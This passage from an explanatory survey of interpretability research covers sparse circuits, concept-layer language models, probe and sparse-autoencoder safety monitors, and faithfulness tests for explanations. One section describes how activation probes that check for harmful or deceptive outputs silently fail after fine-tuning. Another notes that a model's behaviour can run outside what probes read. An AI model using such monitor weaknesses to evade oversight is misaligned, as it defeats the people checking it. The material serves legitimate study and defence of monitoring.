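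The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main parts have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no role in this task. When Gao and colleagues looked at the same nodes across all the training data, only some kept exactly the same meaning. The circuit explains how the model closes strings in this task, but not everything that each of its neurons does.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

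In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head in this circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above the threshold.

Anyone who understands this mechanism can predict that it will fail on long nested lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and the model should mistake the list for a flat one.

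Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model fails on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists misled even dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence than a clear diagram of the circuit, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs that had played no part in finding it.

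But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day by hand. They also simplified the bracket circuit by leaving out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. In circuits for more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Smaller circuits, at a high price

To compare sparse and dense training, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task collapsed, which suggests that the model had no other good way of doing it.

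Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. Even so, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest dense language models.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits, which handle scattered weights better. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They hope to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and to look for the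 same patterns in larger dense models.

Korznikov and colleagues' design restricts which neurons are active and leaves the weights dense. It needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match a dense model's predictions, a much smaller penalty. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one, where chance is 50%. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons, but each explains a single prediction, such as "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work for a whole task. The dense weights also make it harder to trace how one neuron affects another.

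### Did the pruning find the model's own circuits?

The comparison of circuit sizes relies on the pruning program finding circuits that the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

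Drori then gave the program a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" where the next word should be "he", and "when" where it should be "she". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, while the sensible version of the task needed about 10. It should not have found one, because training never gave the model this behaviour. The program had produced the behaviour itself by choosing which nodes to remove.

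Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer was "him". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, which it could not do by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that scored close to zero on these prompts, so a person reading one of those circuits would have learned the wrong rule.

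Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training, and used a harsher form of pruning that set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks using the average (mean ablation) might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The string and bracket circuits are better supported than Drori's, since Gao and colleagues checked them by hand and, for the brackets, correctly predicted how the full model would fail. The 16-fold average depends much more on the pruning method, so it would be worth recalculating with one that passes Drori's tests.

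### Can a single weight be explained?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without pruning the model or choosing a task in advance. They set one nonzero weight to zero and record where in ordinary text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes about 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One successful description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

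A description of a weight is scored by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only on the tokens where the description applies. Suppose removing the weight adds 10 units to the model's total loss. If restoring it on those tokens lowers the loss by 9 units, the *recovery* is 90%. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss by 1 unit, the *inverse* is 10%. A description passes if its recovery is at least 75%, its inverse is at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the tokens. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "always".

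They repeated the test on text the language model had not seen. The strictest version counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples reliably passes. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
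| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed in the sparse models.

This is progress over dense models, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Some may have a meaning that the method can't express. The functions use nearby tokens, so they can't easily express that a phrase refers to a person or that the text is inside an open string. Using a different language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

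A description that passes testing shows when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. It can still correct a hasty label for a neuron. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to be a general number detector, but its nine input weights had different roles, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Bridges to an existing model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to study an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with *bridges*, one before each attention layer and each neuron layer. Each bridge has one part that translates dense activations into sparse ones and another that translates them back.

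Training rewards the bridge for translating activations accurately and for producing hybrids whose predictions match the dense model's. In a hybrid, one model processes the text up to a certain layer, the bridge translates its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers.

A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model and use it to edit the dense one. Gao and colleagues took a channel that represented the type of quote and measured how its activation differed between single-quoted and double-quoted text. They translated this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations while it processed a double-quoted string. The probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they edited the dense model's activations on code ending in "return True" so that the later layers would treat it as "while True", which should be followed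 by a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

These edits show that the dense model's activations have a direction that affects its choice of quote, and that the sparse model can help people find it. They don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because the bridges match activations only at the boundaries between layers, and a dense layer might use hundreds of neurons for what the sparse layer does with two. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything would take too much computation.

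### Splitting the weights after training

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix in an already trained model with two sparse matrices that have nearly the same effect when applied one after the other.

Suppose three outputs each equal the sum of the same three inputs, multiplied by 1 for the first output, 2 for the second and −1 for the third. A dense matrix needs nine connections to compute them. The decomposition can use six by adding a unit in the middle, with three connections that bring in the inputs and three that send their sum to the outputs. That unit can then be a node in a circuit. Real matrices do not decompose this neatly, so the program fixes the number of connections and makes the error as small as it can on a sample of the model's activations.

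Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active features at a time. They report that their method was equally faithful to the original model with less than 1% of the data, and that its circuits needed fewer connections. This held for GPT-2 and for several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

They replaced only one matrix in that largest model, but all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small they also trained the remaining connections further, because small errors can build up from layer to layer. The method takes far less compute than training a sparse model from the start, but its main results concern circuit size and how well the circuits reproduce behaviour. A unit with few connections is easier to trace, but may still have no clear meaning to people.

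### A language model with a layer of named concepts

A language model can also have a concept bottleneck. Most of the network stays dense, and people read the concepts it uses just before it predicts the next token. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, as the largest public model designed to be interpretable.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model of that name as the first that can trace any token it writes to the relevant input, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), puts the model's average benchmark performance within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. If that is right, a concept layer reduces a model's efficiency far less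 than sparse weights do. But the comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect, because the other models also differ in their training data and design.

Users can change the model's concepts while it is running, much as the birdwatcher corrected the colour of a bill. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs identifies the concepts behind a harmful answer and then suppresses them. One example is a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosives.

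These are the developer's own claims, and there are reasons to check them independently. One objection, from a forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, is that training the layer to match concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Successfully suppressing some concepts would be evidence that those concepts affect its decisions, but not that all the others do. Leakage is also possible, as in image models. Guide Labs' software documentation also lists a small correction term that improves the reconstruction of the network's activations. Like the second path in some image bottlenecks, this term might let information bypass the named concepts.

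In one discouraging outside test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced Steerling's predicted concept activations with chosen values and also studied an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. It concludes overall that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors, although the internal representations were nearly perfect. It describes Steerling's 33,732 labelled concepts as medical, which seems inconsistent with the company's example about explosives. If the concepts were not chosen for medicine, a poor match between them and the errors might partly explain the failure.

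### Would fine-tuning make the model unreadable again?

Guide Labs offers concept suppression as a replacement for some fine-tuning. It might remove unwanted behaviour, but suppressing existing concepts can't teach a model a new programming language or this year's medical guidelines.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a weight-sparse model stays readable after fine-tuning. Guide Labs released Steerling without its training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to run such a test on that model.

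Ordinary fine-tuning would probably make a weight-sparse model dense again, because each training step would change weights that had been zero. A developer could prevent this by keeping those weights at zero, as Yan and colleagues do when they retrain the connections in GPT-2 Small. The diagram of the string circuit would then gain no new edges, but the existing edges could still change in strength, and a neuron that used to distinguish single from double quotes might start to respond to something else.

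## Do tools for reading a network still work after it is fine-tuned?

Few language models have sparse weights or a layer of named concepts. To interpret the others, researchers train separate tools on the network's activations, mainly probes and sparse autoencoders. Developers increasingly use probes as safety monitors, which check the activations for signs of a harmful request or a deceptive answer while the model runs. Developers also keep changing the model, by compressing it to save money or fine-tuning it for a new task, but often leave the monitor unchanged. The monitor's scores may then become wrong without anyone noticing.

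### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

To train a linear probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs the network on a few hundred labelled prompts and records the activations for each one. The probe then computes:

*score = w · x + b*

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is an offset that is the same for every input. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The formula *p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))* turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, without changing the network. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about a property, not that the network uses it. A monitor can still be useful even if this is unknown, because it only has to detect the property.

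A probe's weights apply to particular activations in one version of the network. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe's score is the first activation minus 2, where a positive score means "harmful". Suppose fine-tuning then swaps the two, so that each activation carries the information the other used to carry.

| Prompt | Activations before | Probe's score before | Activations after | Frozen probe's score | Retrained probe's score |
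|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 1) | +1 | (1, 3) | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful B | (3, 2) | +1 | (2, 3) | 0 | +1 |
| Harmless C | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless D | (1, 2) | −1 | (2, 1) | 0 | −1 |

After the update, the frozen probe gives A the same score as C and B the same score as D, so it does no better than guessing. The network still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, and a retrained probe that uses the second activation minus 2 separates them perfectly.

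A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary of features by trying to reproduce the activations:

- *features: z = ReLU(E x + c)*
- *reconstruction: x′ = D z*
- *loss = squared distance between x and x′ + λ × sum of z*

E works like thousands of probes, one for each feature, and c holds their offsets. ReLU turns negative results into zero, which switches those features off. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. A larger λ leaves fewer features on. Training usually keeps every column of D at length 1. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalty by doubling the columns and halving z, without switching any features off.

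Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. The name therefore depends on E, which the program fitted to the activations of one network. If fine-tuning changes those activations, a feature named "legal language" may stop activating on legal texts or start activating on other texts.

### Which updates break a probe?

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained one adapter to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to remove private information.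 Testing each adapter both separate from the model's weights and merged into them gave six updates. The seventh was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model.

Duan trained probes to detect whether a prompt was harmful, whether the situation was high-stakes, whether the text contained private information, and whether the model should refuse. For each of these four properties, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, which makes 2,880 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe. Duan could test only 2,520 of them because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

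In the next table, a large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an unusable probe is one with a final AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Cells tested | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
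| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, and this seems to preserve most of its activations too. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. QLoRA had the worst results even though quantization alone did little harm. However, Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, so comparing it with the average of three LoRA adapters is not quite fair.

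Large drops were also more common for some properties than others, occurring in 57% of cells for private information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These percentages include the quantized models. Duan's counts imply that after fine-tuning alone, more than 80% of the private-information cells had a large drop. Those probes also started out weakest, with a median AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.95 or more for the others, so a smaller drop would make them unusable.

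Duan suggests that private information, such as whether a real phone number appears in the text, is a narrow detail that fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad idea like harm. Some adapters were also trained on text containing such information. But training a model to refuse left the refusal probe mostly intact, so changing a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it.

The 2,520 cells amount to far fewer independent tests, because separate and merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same cells and the five probes at each layer shared most of their training data. The main results on fine-tuning come from four adapters on each of two models, both much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Duan used artificial high-stakes prompts generated from templates.

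### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan retrained the probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. As in the two-activation example, the network usually still encoded the property, but in a different direction from the one the old probe measured.

Retraining requires labelled prompts. Realignment avoids this by running the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and recording both sets of activations. A program then finds a matrix, A, that converts the new activations into something close to the old ones. The old probe reads the converted activations:

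*score = w · (A × new activations) + b*

In the example, (3, 1) becomes (1, 3) and (1, 2) becomes (2, 1), and the program would learn from these pairs to swap the numbers back. It would not need labels showing which prompts were harmful. One matrix also works for every probe at the same layer.

Duan tried realignment in 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probes had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the probes in the other 111. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. The averages are more convincing, because realignment returned the private-information probes to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts, the probes got worse, which is good evidence that the matching caused the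 repair.

The owner has to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts. Checking every probe at every layer can take a lot of testing, so Duan trained a program to predict which ones would deteriorate, using only information available before the update. If an owner could recheck 30% of the cells, following the program's ranking would find as many as 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. The program was only slightly better than a lookup table at predicting results for a model left out of its training, so it can help decide what to test first but can't replace testing.

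### Probes that survived much more training

Tsatsos (2026) reports much better results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation: DeepSeek had fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger model R1.

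The probes were trained on XSTest to detect unsafe requests. XSTest has 450 prompts, and the safe ones deliberately use alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source.

The activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos drew a line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model and found that its direction rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures movement only along w. Suppose that in the earlier example, fine-tuning moves the harmful prompts from (3, 1) and (3, 2) to (3, 2) and (3, 3) and leaves the harmless ones in place. The line between the two averages turns by about 27°, but the old probe gives every prompt the same score as before because the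 first activation has not changed.

Something similar seems to have happened in the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% expected if the whole rotation had affected them. Tsatsos found no clear relationship between the size of the rotation and the change in AUC, so a model's owner cannot tell from the angle whether a probe still works.

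A stable AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will behave as before, either. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold raises more false alarms. Duan also defined large drops by AUC, so the low rates of large drops after quantization don't rule out this problem.

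### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Duan's refusal probes, which also used XSTest, were the ones that rarely failed. Their median change in AUC was −0.005, and none became unusable. Tsatsos did not test a probe for private information, the property on which Duan's probes did worst. Much of the difference between the studies may therefore come from which properties the probes were trained to detect.

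The amount of training is a less likely explanation, because distillation on 800,000 examples is a bigger intervention than adding a small adapter. The choice of layer could matter more. Tsatsos selected layers where the training prompts were easy to separate, while Duan counted results from six fixed layers. Duan also read the activations at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer, where fine-tuning may have an especially strong effect. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, which could make the result more stable.

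Neither study changed these choices one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. For now, an owner who fine-tunes a model should test each probe again, even if a similar probe still worked after a similar update elsewhere.

### Do old dictionaries fit new activations?

A common test of a sparse autoencoder replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remains. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues on Mistral-7B, where an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of this ability in the chat model, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. For an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, the base model's autoencoder did poorly on the chat version. Tsatsos also cites Galichin and colleagues, who studied Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and found that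 autoencoders trained on the base models reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. Their features were still relevant but became active in different patterns.

A good reconstruction can hide such changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks and compared its activations and autoencoder features before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After 2,000 examples of a logic task, the similarity in a late layer was 0.960 for the raw activations but only 0.557 for the autoencoder's features. In an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

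A made-up example shows how activations can stay similar while features change. If the activations (10, 1) become (10, −1), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.98 because the large first number dominates, but a feature that responds when the second number is positive has switched off. Low feature similarity can also exaggerate the change, since a feature that was barely on may switch off after a tiny shift. A feature similarity of 0.557 therefore does not mean that fine-tuning replaced almost half of the model's concepts.

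Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed a longer series of updates by training Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time on text generated by the previous version. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on real text for the same amount of training. The original autoencoders fitted the models trained on synthetic text increasingly poorly. In Gemma, the early layer hardly changed and the late layer changed the most.

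Gupte and colleagues define the cost of keeping an old dictionary as:

*staleness = error with the old dictionary − error with the best dictionary for the current activations*

The analysis uses a simplified autoencoder that keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. Suppose two activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. An autoencoder that keeps only the main direction has an error of 1, the variance it discards. If an update rotates the main direction by 30°, the old autoencoder's error becomes 9 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 3. An autoencoder adapted to the new direction would still have an error of 1, so the staleness is the difference, 2.

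Adapting the real autoencoders to each new version removed most of the extra error but did not always restore their usefulness. In Pythia, probes that used all the features could still recover the properties that Gupte and colleagues tested for. Probes limited to the best one, two or five features did worse than on the model trained on real text, even after adaptation. The information had spread over more features, which would make it harder to find one feature per concept. Gemma did not show this effect consistently.

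These models deteriorated more than most fine-tuned models would. After five rounds, Pythia's perplexity (how poorly it predicts the next word) on real text was more than twice the comparison model's. Developers also usually mix synthetic text with real text. Gupte and colleagues trained each series of models only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

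Changes that make an old tool unreliable can also be evidence of what fine-tuning did. *Model diffing* looks for features or circuits that differ between two models. In a simple version that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers run the same prompts through the old and new models and apply the old model's autoencoder to both sets of activations. Features that are much more active in the new model may be what the update added or strengthened. Researchers can then increase or suppress those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues cite work that used this approach to find features responsible for misaligned behaviour in a fine-tuned model.

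Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on legal contracts, and an autoencoder trained on the new model has a feature for confidentiality clauses. The feature might be there because the model changed or just because the new texts contain more of these clauses. To separate the two explanations, researchers can adapt the base model's autoencoder in stages:

1. They train it on the base model's activations for the contracts. New features at this stage probably come from the texts.
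2. They train it on the fine-tuned model's activations for ordinary text.
3. They train it on the fine-tuned model's activations for the contracts. Features that appear only now are the best candidates for what fine-tuning introduced.

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for both models. Each model has its own encoder, so the models can have different numbers of activations. The user looks for features that are much more active in one model than in the other.

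Crosscoders can wrongly identify features as new. One cause is the penalty that keeps features sparse, and a different sparsity rule reduces these errors. Rotation is harder to deal with, because if fine-tuning turns the direction for unsafe requests by 30°, as in the distilled models, the dictionary may list the same concept as two features, one lost and one new. Barez and colleagues recommend treating features found in only one model as hypotheses to test further.

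All these methods need access to activations. When a company keeps its model's activations private, a language model can instead read many pairs of answers from the old and new versions and summarise how they differ, though this doesn't reveal what changed inside the network. Barez and colleagues report that this approach matched one based on autoencoders in many respects and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

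### Training the model to stay readable

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the performance of probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A realignment map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases. Correcting only for rotation recovered about half of the change, so the map also had to stretch or skew the activations.

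Dingeto proposes training the model itself to keep chosen information readable. The method, called RECAP, adds linear probes to one of the model's layers and trains them together with the model:

*loss = next-word error + w × probe error*

Here the number w sets how much the probes' errors count. The model's own weights now change to make the probes more accurate. Unlike a concept bottleneck, RECAP doesn't force the model to use the chosen information to produce an answer.

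Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M by training the model so that its activations made it easy to tell which of 64 chosen words had just appeared in the text. New probes trained afterwards detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary version of the model. The next-word loss rose by 0.010, equivalent to giving the right word about 1% less probability, but this rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the rise in loss was equivalent to giving the right word 13% to 18% less probability.

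Testing with new probes was important because the built-in probes could have low error even when training had not made the words readable. In an early attempt with 512 words, the built-in probes learned to predict that every word was absent, which was nearly always right because the words were rare. Giving present and absent words equal weight in the loss solved the problem.

One use for such a model is to check written descriptions of its activations. Dingeto trained a second model to write these descriptions and used the probes to test the claims in them. The probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of about 0.96 with RECAP, compared with 0.82 without it. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that received the highest scores on an automatic measure of description quality. The RECAP model's probes still detected the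 false claims with an AUC of 0.95, while the ordinary model's probes did no better than guessing.

The readability did not last through ordinary fine-tuning. When Dingeto continued training without the built-in probes, the AUC for the 64 words fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000, close to the ordinary model's level. Dingeto trained new probes at each point, so outdated probe weights did not cause the decline. The information had become harder to read with any linear probe, and realigning an old one would not have fixed that, which makes this a more serious problem than the one Duan repaired. Using the built-in probes at every tenth training step prevented much of the loss, but anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to do this each time.

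RECAP also covers only the information that its developers choose in advance. For the next 64 most common words, its probes were no better at detecting false claims than probes on an ordinary model. Even for the chosen words, changing the relevant activations had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. A model could therefore keep accurate information in the activations that the probes read, while the computation that determines its behaviour happens elsewhere.

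## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

Dingeto's probes showed that an account of a model's activations can be accurate without explaining the model's behaviour. Researchers usually test whether an explanation is true of a model by changing something in the input or inside the network, then checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Convincing pictures that ignore the model

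An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a classifier or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with saliency maps for an image classifier and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Given a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird, which is the part of the image most people would expect a bird classifier to use. As an explanation of the classifier, this outline would be plausible but not faithful, because it would be the same even if the classifier relied entirely on the branch behind the bird.

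People cannot tell whether a map is true of the model by looking at it more carefully. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a map highlights the bird, either the classifier uses the bird, or it uses something else and the map is wrong. When a map highlights the background, either the classifier or the explanation method could be at fault.

One review found 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Three of the best-known tests for image explanations date from 2018 or earlier. Researchers still use versions of them, but later work has shown that each can give misleading results.

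### Deleting the most important features

The deletion test evaluates explanations that rank an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier's output. A program replaces the pixels with a neutral value, such as grey, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the classifier's score as more of the image disappears. If the explanation is faithful, the score should drop quickly. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a bird. If deleting the top tenth of the pixels lowers this to 30% with one explanation and 70% with another, the first explanation does better. Researchers usually summarize the result as the area under the curve of scores, and a smaller area is better.

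The insertion test instead starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Both tests take little computation because they need only the trained model. The main objection is that an image with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the image is strange, not because it has lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

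The replacement value can also change which input a good explanation should rank first. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, and in one example a = 1 and b = 5. Replacing a with 0 lowers the score by 3 and replacing b with 0 lowers it by 5, so b should rank first. If the averages in the data are 0 for a and 4 for b, replacing each input with its average lowers the score by 3 for a and 1 for b, so a should rank first.

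*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for linear models. Methods that multiply each input by its weight are optimal when the test replaces inputs with zero, while methods that use the weights alone are optimal when it adds random noise. The paper also compared more than 15 explanation methods on a standard image network and found that the deletion test ranked them very differently depending on the replacement. A researcher could therefore choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

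Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score builds up while the images are still very unfamiliar to the network, so the test may mostly favor maps that quickly make the image look normal. None of the existing replacement images they tried both removed information and kept the images familiar. They propose generating a replacement image for each network that produces almost no activation in that network's second-to-last layer, and they report that this improves the balance between the two goals.

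Deletion and insertion tests remain common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement because the results are known to depend on such settings. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and measures how likely the predicted class is to change.

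*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that neither test constrains the computation inside the network, a problem that better replacements would not fix. A classifier might recognise a few remaining pixels by a different computation from the one it used on the whole photograph, and the test would not detect this.

### When two tests of faithfulness disagree

For text, an explanation often consists of a few selected words. Two popular measures, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces to DeYoung and colleagues, are:

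- *sufficiency = score for the full text − score for the selected words alone*
- *comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score for the text without the selected words*

The words that a faithful explanation selects should preserve the prediction on their own (low sufficiency), and removing them should damage it (high comprehensiveness).

Imagine a model that reads the review "five stars, must see". It gives a 90% probability that the review is positive if at least one of the two phrases is complete, and 50% otherwise.

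| Selected words | Score for these words alone | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five, stars | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| five, must | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. The second does better on comprehensiveness because removing one word from each phrase breaks both phrases. The measures disagree without either being wrong, because they test different properties and this model has two separate routes to the same answer.

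Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and a third, *infidelity*. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a number. It is the average squared error of using those numbers to predict how the output will change when the input changes.

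They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because measuring it requires first deciding what the explanation implies about the model, which altered inputs to try, and how to combine the results. The intended use can settle some of these choices. In the US, for example, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some parts of it but left others unresolved.

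In the review example, sufficiency seems right for someone who wants to know which words are enough to produce a positive prediction, and comprehensiveness for someone who wants to know which words to remove to prevent one. A report that an explanation is "faithful" is hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to deal with the problem of unfamiliar images. The procedure is:

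1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
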